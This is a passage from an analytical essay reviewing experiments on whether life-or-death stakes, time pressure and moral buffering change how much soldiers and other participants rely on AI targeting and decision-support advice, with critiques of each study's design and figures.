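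Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. This preference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias. In the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the team reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion and describes fears of automation bias as widespread.

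The researchers also tested a version of the system that explained its recommendations, and this weakened the preference for human intelligence. According to the abstract, explanation reduces the aversion and leads to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations, whereas Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated the gap". Either way, much of the participants' reluctance seems to have come from the system giving no reasons, which an army can change by redesigning the interface. Anyone using the study to predict reliance in war would need to know how much the fielded system explains.

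It is also unclear whether the explanations improved the decisions. A gap between two approval rates can close because people approve more of the machine's strikes or fewer of the analysts' strikes, and the difference matters greatly to people living near the targets. An explanation is also not always a sign of sound advice, since software can generate reasons for a wrong target as fluently as for a right one.

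The study's finding on collateral damage bears most directly on stakes. Participants became more reluctant to rely on the machine when more lives were at risk, as the argument predicts. But in a strike with heavy collateral damage, civilians will die even if the machine has identified the target correctly. Participants may have been reluctant because they wanted a human being to share the responsibility for those deaths, rather than because they feared the machine was wrong.

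These lives were also hypothetical, so nobody died if a participant approved a strike, and no enemy escaped if a participant refused one. Refusing therefore had no bad consequences, and participants who had followed the public criticism of AI targeting might have thought it the more respectable answer. In a wartime headquarters, an officer who keeps refusing strikes may have to explain to a superior why targets are getting away. The survey described the harm of a wrong strike vividly enough to affect people's answers, but it didn't include any comparable pressure to approve strikes. Its results are hard to reconcile with testimony about Israeli targeting in Gaza, in which officers describe approving a machine's targets within seconds.

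A more basic problem with using *Black Box Warfare* as evidence that studies without real stakes overstate reliance is that it had no real stakes itself, and it found low reliance. Using it to predict behavior in war requires assuming that real deaths would push officers in the same direction as described deaths, but more strongly. That may be true, but the study cannot show it because it involved no real deaths.

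Finally, officers can prefer human intelligence and still show a great deal of automation bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they approve 80% of the wrong strikes that analysts recommend and 65% of the wrong strikes that a machine recommends. They trust the machine less than they trust the analysts, but they still approve most of its mistakes. Their preference may also be rational. An officer who knows how good the analysts are, but not how often the software fails, has good reason to want more information before killing someone on the software's advice. The general public made similar distinctions in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. People changed their answers most often for a human analyst with extensive testing and training, but if the adviser was still in testing, they were more likely to change for an algorithm than for a human.

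### The trainee officers who ignored the labels

A smaller Australian study simulated the decision to shoot more directly. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe experiments from August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds, in each of which a stranger approached or walked past the friendly soldiers. Trainees steered a crosshair with a mouse and could click to shoot, but were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

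In one series of clips the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the stranger was a real threat and wrong if the object was harmless. They added boxes and labels to some clips to imitate software that recognises objects in a video feed. Some of the labels were wrong.

Trainees did about as well with correct labels as with wrong ones or none, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar machine, especially when the decision is ethically serious.

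The published estimates make this result more troubling. Read as an ordinary logistic model with the other variables at their averages, they imply that in the sharper rifle-and-camera clips, trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. That means they shot people with cameras about seven times in ten, so correct labels could have improved their decisions considerably. Perhaps the trainees mistook the camera for a weapon and disregarded a label that would have corrected them. Or perhaps they saw the camera but thought the stranger's approach was hostile anyway, in which case the label told them nothing new. In the sharper gun-and-phone clips, they were right about 95% of the time, so labels could hardly have helped.

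The study could also have missed a fairly large effect, such as a drop of eight or nine percentage points in wrongful shootings, which would make the tool well worth having. The researchers divided the 81 trainees' 972 decisions among four analyses. For correct labels on the sharper camera clips, the margin of error around the estimated share of correct decisions runs from roughly 22% to 38%, compared with the average of 29%.

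Still, the trainees show that people can disregard a machine when nobody is in danger, though it is harder to say why they did. Dobos and colleagues told them before the experiment that the labels might be inaccurate or misleading, and acknowledge that this may have led some of them to ignore the labels altogether. The West Point cadets were also less swayed by an adviser that was still in testing, which gives that explanation some support. But the Australian study had no second group of trainees who received no warning, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the warning and how much from a general preference for trusting what they saw themselves.

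A warning like this may make people rely on AI somewhat less, as real stakes are supposed to, because it gives them a reason to doubt the machine. If so, a peacetime study can make participants wary just by telling them the truth about the software. They may even be warier than the officer in war, whose superiors have said that the system works.

The task also made the labels easy to ignore. A gunner watching live video can judge the target without the software, but an officer approving strikes from a list may have only the information the system provides. The Australian result probably applies more to soldiers with a direct view of the target than to targeting staffs.

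### Paying people to be right

To measure the effect of stakes, a researcher has to change them and keep everything else the same. Researchers can do this with money but not with lives. The usual assumption is that money makes people try harder, which makes them more accurate. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the way this works alongside AI advice as largely unexplored.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, expected higher stakes to reduce reliance on wrong advice and found the opposite. His 52 online participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures, which had the disease if they showed at least two of its symptoms. Participants first judged 40 images without AI. They then judged the same images in a different order, without being told they were the same, and this time saw an AI's diagnosis beside each image, which was wrong for 12 of the 40.

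Johnson told 24 of the participants that the disease was mild and that they would earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. He told the other 28 that it was life-threatening, that its treatment was invasive, and that they would earn a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. He eventually paid everyone £4.50. Participants who agreed with the AI every time would have scored 70%. Under the announced rules, the raised-stakes group would have lost the whole bonus for that score and the other group only part of it, so the raised-stakes group had more reason to question the AI.

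| Median participant | Lower stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 42% | 33% |
| Changed a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 61% | 67% |

People with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate. They also gave up correct answers more often when the AI contradicted them, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). A cruder measure, the share of the AI's mistakes on which the participant also ended up wrong, did differ significantly between the groups. The difference in how often people accepted good advice could easily be due to chance.

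The extra time does not seem to have helped. In the lower-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to hold on to a correct answer, and the odds roughly tripled for each standard deviation of additional time. This advantage disappeared in the raised-stakes group, since the two odds ratios Johnson reports, 3.09 and 0.32, multiply to about 1. His abstract goes further and says that participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the estimates support the milder conclusion that thinking for longer did not help them.

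If time spent roughly indicates checking, higher stakes raised the checking rate but lowered the detection rate enough to cancel the benefit. Time is an imperfect measure, though, because people also slow down when they are anxious or unsure. Johnson suggests that the images were hard enough to make participants doubt their own judgement, and that under pressure they deferred to the AI. On an easier task, the extra effort might have helped.

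The experiment had only 52 participants, too few to support strong conclusions. The size of the bonus, the required accuracy, the seriousness of the disease and an on-screen warning all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Both groups also gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so the life-threatening story may not have made the decisions feel more serious. If it didn't, the experiment mainly compared two ways of paying people, not two levels of stakes.

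Other recent experiments give the view more support. In one of those in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers. This was sensible, because access to the advice lowered the share of correct answers whether or not money was at stake. In another experiment, which tied payment to each question, money made people more accurate only when they could get AI advice. The incentive therefore seems to have changed how people handled the advice, rather than just making them think harder in general.

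These experiments may conflict with Johnson's because of how participants received the advice. In the first of these experiments, participants chose whether to ask for advice, so a wary person could go without it. Johnson's participants were shown the AI's diagnosis whether they wanted it or not. Perhaps stakes make people less inclined to consult a machine but no better at resisting its advice once they have seen it. A targeting staff is usually in the position of Johnson's participants, because it receives recommendations without asking for them.

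### Blame as a stake

Participants in these experiments risked losing a bonus, which is far less serious than what an officer risks by being wrong. They also risked a different kind of loss, because none of them had to defend a decision before an inquiry.

The argument that stakes lower reliance assumes that people who fear blame will distrust the machine. Dobos and colleagues describe a reason to expect the reverse, which some writers call moral buffering. A soldier who kills the wrong people after following a machine can share the responsibility with the system or the commanders who authorised it, while one who acted on personal judgement has to live with having made that choice. This protection matters more when the outcome is worse, so the prospect of a terrible mistake could make soldiers more willing to follow a machine's recommendation. Johnson also mentions diffusion of responsibility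 as a possible reason why his raised-stakes group deferred to the AI.

How blame affects an officer's reliance on AI probably depends on what the officer expects to have to explain. An officer who expects investigators to ask what evidence he examined has good reason to examine some, while one who expects them to ask why he overruled a system that headquarters had approved is safest agreeing with it. An officer may reasonably fear both questions, the first after approving a wrong strike and the second after rejecting a correct warning. Armies could influence this by deciding in peacetime what their investigators will ask. Researchers could test the effect fairly cheaply by telling half of the participants in an exercise that they will have to justify their checks and the other half that they will have to justify every rejection of the system's advice.

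### Whether wariness spares good advice

Even if real stakes do lower reliance, armies would want to know which advice people stop following. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes and is right about 90, and compare three hypothetical officers. The first accepts every recommendation. The second rejects 30% of them, regardless of whether they are right. The third checks 80% of them, catches 80% of the wrong ones among those checked, and never rejects good advice.

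| Invented officer | Recommendations accepted | Wrong strikes | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Blanket sceptic | 70 | 7 | 27 |
| Checker | 93.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

The blanket sceptic relies on the machine far less than the checker but approves almost twice as many wrong strikes. A researcher who counted only how often people accepted recommendations would conclude that the sceptic was more careful.

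None of the experiments shows that higher stakes make people check the advice they are given. In *Black Box Warfare*, people approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine. This fits blanket scepticism, but approval rates alone cannot rule out that they were rejecting the weaker cases. The Australian trainees disregarded right and wrong labels alike. Johnson's experiment came closest to a direct test, because he scored responses to good and bad advice separately. Raising the stakes did not significantly change how often participants accepted good advice and, if anything, made them worse at rejecting bad advice. In the payment experiments, people asked for advice less often and gave better answers, but the advice did more harm than good, so using less of it would have raised accuracy even if people had avoided it indiscriminately.

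People with a lot at stake may also decline to decide. In the experiment that tied payment to each question, money made participants more willing to say they did not know, with or without AI advice. Similarly, an officer who has time can send a target back for another day of surveillance. The aircraft task at West Point allowed only "friendly" or "hostile", and the Australian gunner could only shoot or let the clip run out. If real stakes mainly make officers postpone doubtful strikes, studies that force a choice will miss most of the effect. Officers can postpone only while the target stays where it is and no one is shooting at them, so postponing would seldom help an air-defence crew.

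## The view that war makes people rely on AI more

Some people argue that soldiers will rely on AI more in war than studies without real stakes suggest. They think a wartime headquarters won't have time to send a doubtful target back for more surveillance. Recommendations may arrive faster than anyone can check them, and after hundreds of correct ones, checking may seem pointless. Participants in a calm study see a few dozen at most. They also have no real killing to answer for, while soldiers can put part of the blame for one on the AI.

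Legal scholars have emphasised this argument. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting affect human judgement, and that cognitive biases could lead armies to break the laws of war, especially the duty to take precautions in attack. They also reject the idea that these systems need little regulation because they only assist a human. The duty to take precautions includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so rarely checking the AI's output can be a legal failing as well as a practical one.

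In a 2025 policy note for HCSS, a Dutch research institute, Dorsey also fears that software will reduce judgements of proportionality to "mere numerical computations". Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly warns that speeding up targeting may encourage over-reliance on unverified output. These warnings are based on how the systems work and on reports from recent wars, including Gaza. They identify plausible causes of reliance but do not measure their strength.

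### Haste and volume

Haste could matter more than stakes because a staff has limited time to check recommendations. Suppose a staff has *H* minutes of checking time in each hour, *N* recommendations arrive in that hour, and a proper check takes *t* minutes. The checking rate *c* cannot exceed *H*/(*Nt*). The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that ten officers do nothing but check, so *H* is 600, and that a proper check takes ten minutes.

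| Recommendations per hour | Highest possible checking rate | Minutes available for each if the staff look at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 15 |
| 120 | 50% | 5 |
| 600 | 10% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.6 |

This limit does not depend on how much harm a wrong strike would do. At 40 recommendations an hour, officers who fear killing the wrong people can check every one. At 600, the same officers can either check one in ten properly or glance at each for a minute. Glancing at each keeps *c* high but probably lowers the detection rate *d*.

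Haste increases reliance on AI only if unchecked advice is carried out. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, so a crew that did nothing followed the computer. If every strike needs a person's approval, an overloaded staff could leave unexamined targets alone, and haste would then reduce reliance. Experiments on haste should vary whether a strike goes ahead when nobody responds, because armies use both arrangements.

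Recent experiments on time pressure have mostly studied civilians. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance programmers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded their work and estimated how many steps each task would have taken without AI. By this estimate, AI saved the one-hour group 45% of the steps and the four-hour group 31%. The one-hour group also reused more of the AI's output directly and spent less time going back and forth with the AI.

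This is weaker support than it seems. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as established that haste raises reliance, and ran the experiment to see whether their new measure would detect this. Hurried programmers also kept more AI-written code, a more familiar measure of reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Handing more work to a machine is also different from accepting more of its mistakes. However, programmers who handed over more work generally understood the finished software less well, which could make later errors harder to find. A headquarters exercise that counted only accepted recommendations might miss this kind of change.

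The effect of time pressure also depends on when it occurs. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, a study of American ambulance crews, cite research showing that people rely on AI more when they have had little time to look at a case before the AI's advice arrives. Having enough time after the advice arrives makes them less likely to follow it blindly. An officer working through a list of machine-generated targets may have too little time both before and after. Most reliance experiments ask for a first answer before showing the advice, so they protect participants only from having too little time beforehand.

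### The French pilots who preferred a human

People in a hurry do not always prefer the machine. In Marchand, Maille and colleagues' *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (2024), 37 French student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators flew simulated close air support missions, which attack enemy targets near friendly troops. The operational group came from fighter squadrons and had flown real close air support missions.

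In each of 64 trials, participants saw two satellite images of different places that both fitted the target's description. One image came from a soldier guiding the aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. The screen showed each source's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and participants had five seconds to choose.

| | Students | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
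| Chose the human when the human was more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Chose the AI when the AI was more reliable | 63% | 72% |
| Chose the human when both were equally reliable | 60% | 71% |

The older, more experienced aircrew preferred the human when the human and the AI were equally reliable, although Marchand and colleagues had expected them to favour the AI. The students also tended to prefer the human, but that result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Both groups usually chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability.

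The researchers conclude that automation bias was absent, by which they mean that participants did not favour an automated aid when other help was available. The experiment could not measure automation bias in the sense of following wrong advice, because the researchers had matched the two images to be equally plausible and participants had no evidence that could expose an error. It also cannot show whether haste changed anyone's choice, since everyone had five seconds. It does show that aircrew on a tight deadline do not necessarily favour the machine when a human adviser offers an alternative, but a targeting officer who receives only the machine's recommendations has no such alternative.

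Marchand and colleagues suggest that the riskiness of the mission may have put participants off the AI, and recommend repeating the experiment with lower moral stakes. The earlier research they review on risk has mixed results. In several studies, people favoured automation less as risk rose. But in a 2012 experiment by Lyons and Stokes, 40 participants from an air base chose the automated aid more often as risk rose. A similar experiment with 126 students found no significant difference. Marchand and colleagues think age and professional experience may explain the conflict, but no one has varied these two factors and risk together.

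### When the system is nearly always right

Checking an AI's advice is less useful when the AI has a good record. If the probability that the advice is right rises from 0.9 to 0.99, each check prevents a tenth as much harm on average. Officers who check less as the system improves may therefore be using their time sensibly.

Experiments rarely last long enough to build up such a record. The West Point cadets saw ten timed pictures, whereas a headquarters that handles 200 recommendations a day reaches 1,000 in five days. For someone who starts with no idea how good a system is, a standard statistical rule, the rule of succession, puts the chance that the next recommendation is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* correct ones. That is about 8% after ten and 0.1% after 1,000.

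This estimate is sound only if errors are discovered and the future resembles the past. If nobody investigates a strike on the wrong house, it is recorded as a success. Holbrook and colleagues, whose experiments on drone strikes are discussed below, mention the practice of assuming that people killed in strikes were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. The future will no longer resemble the past once an enemy learns to deceive the system.

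Cummings describes how a good record can change the way people use a machine's advice. Her example is APACHE, a system that estimates when further treatment of a hospital patient would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but she argues that if its recommendations keep being accurate, overworked staff may come to treat them as a rule of thumb, and then as the default. People may also pay less attention. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor an automated system notice failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. Long runs of correct advice could therefore lower both *c* and *d*, even in people who are rested and safe.

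### Moral buffering

Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also developed the idea of a moral buffer that Dobos and colleagues mention. She uses the term for something between people and the results of their actions, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that lets them distance themselves morally from what they do. She distinguishes it from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off one's moral objections to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer can make disengagement easier, but a conscientious officer may have one without wanting it.

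Part of the effect comes from distance. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, and 35% refused when they could not. Another part comes from treating the computer as an agent that can be at fault. A doctor might say that the computer ended the life support, and a commander might say that he only followed the computer's recommendation. Cummings also worries that the cheerful cartoon dog used as the help feature in a military planning tool might make planning deaths feel less serious.

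Her paper is an argument and includes no experiment. For a buffer to raise reliance, the machine has to make people feel less responsible, and feeling less responsible has to make them follow its advice more. The evidence for the second step is an experiment she describes, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). People who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission. If having to justify a decision makes people check more, a machine that makes them feel less responsible could make them check less. But the same result supports the opposing view, because officers in war may have to justify their decisions to an inquiry.

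*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) provides evidence for the first step. Cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack enemies when there was a risk of collateral damage. They did this without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards restraint. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's advice influenced their decisions, and they said they felt less responsible when working with either AI.

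An indirect measure of agency, the sense of having caused an outcome oneself, rose in the morally difficult cases. Cadets may therefore have told the researchers that the AI shared the responsibility while still feeling that they had acted. It is also unclear from the experiment whether the cadets who felt less responsible followed the AI more. Cadets also reported less responsibility when the AI leaned towards restraint, so a moral buffer need not lead to more killing.

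Experiments with money suggest that people sometimes use an AI to ease their conscience. In NYU Engelberg Center's *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money with another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who did gave away less. Generous people were more likely than selfish people to involve the AI, perhaps because keeping the money would have bothered them more. If using an AI this way becomes more appealing as a decision becomes more morally uncomfortable, studies without real deaths will understate its appeal. Still, an officer who approves a strike usually gains nothing personally, and handing over a decision is different from taking advice. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports that people in 13 experiments behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI, but that many wanted to do the tasks themselves afterwards.

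Blame from others could also push officers to rely on AI more. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people judged a drone pilot who could launch a strike against terrorists, risking a child's life, or cancel it, risking a terrorist attack. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching. If superiors judge the same way, an officer takes a greater personal risk by rejecting a machine's recommendation to strike than by following it.

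Some cadets resist the buffer, at least when they have time to reflect. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, American cadets received advice on moral dilemmas from a robot or a human over three months. In written comments, many of those advised by the robot doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But these comments are weaker evidence than the cadets' choices, because people may not notice or admit that they have deferred to a machine.

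### Holbrook's simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how far civilians follow a machine when the story involves killing. In the first, 135 American undergraduates worked with a human-like robot that either stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second, 423 American adults each worked online with one of three robots that varied in how human they seemed.

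To make the deaths vivid, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, along with a drone firing a missile and the devastation after a strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians just by refusing to fire. Participants reported taking the task seriously.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, then the participant chose again and decided whether to fire. Participants never learned whether they had been right. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its answers were random.

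| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against the first identification on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The rates of changed answers include changes that corrected a wrong first answer. We can estimate how often students gave up a correct one by assuming that their first choices were as accurate in these trials as overall (72.1%). Students changed their answers in 58.3% of these trials, and their accuracy fell by 18.3 points, so they went from right to wrong in 38.3% of the trials and from wrong to right in 20%. They therefore gave up about 53% of their correct answers when the robot contradicted them (38.3 divided by 72.1). They also changed about 72% of their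 wrong answers, so they still had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

The same calculation suggests that the online adults changed 70% of their correct answers but only 62% of their wrong ones. But the paper found that people were less likely to change a correct answer, so the published figures are inconsistent under this assumption. If that finding and the overall rate of changes are both right, the adults changed between about 50% and 67% of their correct answers.

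The fall in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their first answer, so accuracy barely changed. Across all the students' trials, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, a news release from Holbrook's university, UC Merced, makes the overall loss seem larger by describing a fall from about 70% to about 50%.

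Participants also had little chance of discovering that the robot was useless. Two observers who were each right 72% of the time, and who made errors independently, would disagree in about five of 12 trials (40%). The random robot disagreed in six, and without feedback nobody could reliably notice the difference. People who changed their answers had also been less confident initially, and in the second experiment participants on average rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Following the robot was therefore often reasonable, given what participants knew.

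Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people show "a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI in life-or-death decisions". Their experiments show that vivid descriptions of dead civilians are not enough to make people reject a machine's advice. They cannot show whether those descriptions raised or lowered reliance, because no group did the task with a harmless story. They also did not include a human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident stranger.

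The experiments also did not test how people act when they are rushed or can check the evidence. Participants could take as long as they liked over their final choice, but they could no longer see the marked pictures, so they had to check the robot's answers from memory. The researchers acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant experience. They suggest that combat might make people treat machines more like human teammates and trust them more, but they did not test this.

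One result supports the view that stakes make people warier. Participants in both experiments were less willing to change their answer after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist wrong advice to harm more than wrong advice to hold back.

Unlike Holbrook's participants, the Australian trainees who ignored labels on video had the evidence in front of them. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports those experiments more fully and limits the finding to simple situations in which people trust their own perception. Both studies described lethal decisions, but people followed the machine much more in Holbrook's, where they were unsure of what they had seen. The tasks also differed in other ways.

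### Who sets the pace

One objection is that trained staffs slow down when lives are at risk. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* became warier of the machine when more civilians might die, and armies also build delays into their procedures. An article in JUSTICE, a lawyers' association journal, describes Israeli rules that confine AI to an early stage of intelligence gathering and require corroboration and legal review afterwards. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that armies are unusually able to control how people use AI, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. She also warns that merely putting a human in front of the machine gives a false sense of security.

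Those who expect reliance to rise reply that the staff does not set its own pace. In air defence, the enemy largely sets it. For targeting, commanders decide how many targets they want by morning and how many people will review them. If the number of targets rises tenfold and the number of legal advisers stays the same, each adviser has a tenth of the time per target, however careful the written procedure is. The American army's ambition to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour shows that pressure for speed can come from senior leaders.

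This reply is persuasive about staffs that cannot refuse work, but high reliance isn't inevitable, because a commander can ask for fewer strikes or assign more reviewers. Sometimes, though, a commander should order people to rely on the machine. As an example, Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer controls the aircraft better.

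If much of the extra reliance in war comes from pace, researchers can study it without putting anyone in danger. They could give trained staffs 40, 120 or 600 recommendations an hour, plant errors, and record which evidence each officer opens. They could also vary whether the system acts or waits when nobody responds, and whether the first error comes after 20 correct recommendations or 1,000. These experiments would show how *c* and *d* change with haste and with a long record of success, but they would not reproduce the moral buffer around a real killing.

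The same exercise could test remedies for over-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only on request, because such methods reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Thinking first takes time, so it may work when people get 40 recommendations an hour but fail when they get 600.

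## Whether people choose differently when consequences are real

The disagreement about stakes is partly about how people behave when their choices have real consequences. Psychologists and economists have studied this by comparing hypothetical choices with choices that involve real money, food or pain. Their participants had no AI to advise them, so the results are only indirect evidence about reliance on AI, but they show how much hypothetical choices can differ from real ones.

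Hypothetical bias is the difference between people's choices in hypothetical situations and their choices when the consequences are real. It can distort an average, for example if officers approve 60% of strikes in a survey but 80% in a war. It can also distort predictions about individuals, if the officers who are most cautious in a survey are not the most cautious in war. Either error can occur without the other, so a study that gets the average badly wrong can still correctly identify the most cautious officers.

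### Money for another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, offered 20 people a choice between keeping money and sparing a stranger pain. Each participant met the stranger, who was secretly working with the researchers, felt a mild sample shock, and then received £20. In each of 20 rounds, the stranger faced a painful shock, which the participant could weaken by spending part of £1 or stop by spending all of it. A video showed the stranger's hand reacting. At the end, a random draw could multiply the participant's remaining money by up to ten. The researchers had filmed the shocks beforehand, and they excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up.

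Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep an average of £1.53. The people who thought the shocks were real kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would do less harm if the choice was real. The view that real stakes make soldiers rely on AI less draws on a similar intuition, that people are more careful about harming others when the harm is real.

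Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it, so someone who would have paid to stop half of them had no obvious way to say so. The real version offered 20 separate choices, which let people keep many amounts in between. The average and spread of the written answers match what we would see if 24 people kept nothing and two kept all £20.

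Context also affected people's choices. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues tried three more hypothetical versions. The first was a longer written description, and the second took people through all 20 rounds on a computer. The third repeated the whole laboratory procedure, including the meeting and the sample shock, but with imaginary money, imaginary shocks and a blank screen instead of the video. People kept more imaginary money with each version, and in the third they kept about as much as people had kept when the money was real (*p* = 0.91). With only 15 people in that group, the comparison could have missed a difference of about £3, but it is unlikely to have missed one of £11.

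The scenario's lack of detail seems to have caused most of the gap between hypothetical and real choices, and making the money and the shocks real added little. If the same is true of soldiers, a command-post exercise should predict behaviour in war better than a vignette does, even though neither involves real deaths.

It is less clear why context had this effect. The computer version and the full procedure had the same 20 rounds, but people kept more after they had met the stranger and felt a shock. One might have expected those experiences to make them kinder. Perhaps the sample shock taught them that the pain was milder than they had imagined. People in the real version rated it at only 3.25 out of 10 on average. An officer who has seen what a bomb does to a house has learned that the harm is worse than they had imagined, so richer context won't always make people more willing to do harm.

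FeldmanHall and colleagues argue that people who only imagine a choice follow the rule against hurting others because imaginary money doesn't tempt them much. The Israeli personnel surveyed in *Black Box Warfare* may also have followed this rule, because refusing a strike had no consequences for them. The survey may therefore overstate how often officers would refuse in a war. Its comparison between machine and human intelligence could still hold if wartime pressure to approve strikes raised the approval rates for both by about the same amount.

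### Mice in a laboratory and meals in Uganda

The participants in that experiment profited from the harm. When people have nothing to gain, the results are less consistent.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, adapted the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. They showed 192 Belgian students two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse got a shock. Another 83 students read about the situation and said what they would do. In the laboratory, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of those who only read about the situation said they would not press it.

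Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had found the reverse in their own experiment. British and Chinese participants decided whether five children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal, or one other child would instead. Fewer people switched the loss to the single child when the meals were real.

| Participants who redirected the harm to one victim | Hypothetical | Real |
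|---|---|---|
| Mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

In a reply to their critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) suggest several reasons why the two experiments' results conflict. One experiment involved inflicting pain, and the other taking away a benefit that the children would not have had without the experiment. The mice were also in the room, whereas the children were on another continent and the effect on their meals was weeks away.

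These reasons are plausible, but no one has varied them one at a time. Perhaps seeing five animals about to suffer pushes people to act, while reluctance to pick a victim matters more at a distance. If so, the mouse experiment better resembles the situation of an air-defence crew with seconds to stop a visible threat, and the meals experiment better resembles that of a targeting staff choosing among distant people on a screen. Real consequences would then make the crew readier to act and the staff more hesitant. This inference is tentative because it rests on only two experiments, which also differed in their participants and victims.

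The meals experiment supports relative validity in one respect. The British participants were more willing than the Chinese participants to redirect the loss, by 18 percentage points when the choice was hypothetical and 31 when it was real. The hypothetical answers overestimated how many people in each group would act, but correctly predicted which group would be more willing.

Colman and colleagues also object to deceiving participants. Deceived people stay suspicious for months, which can spoil later studies, and researchers may not notice when a deception fails. The students in the mouse experiment were on average 55% sure that no shock would follow, so for many of them the choice was closer to a gamble on whether the shock was real. Bostyn and Roets answer that leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. Armies would have the same problem if they told a crew in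 an exercise that its targets were real. If the crew found out later, it might doubt a true warning the next time.

### Whether hypothetical answers identify the right people

An army might use a survey to find the officers least likely to approve a bad strike. This would work as long as the officers who are more cautious in the survey are also more cautious in reality, even if the average level of caution differs between the two.

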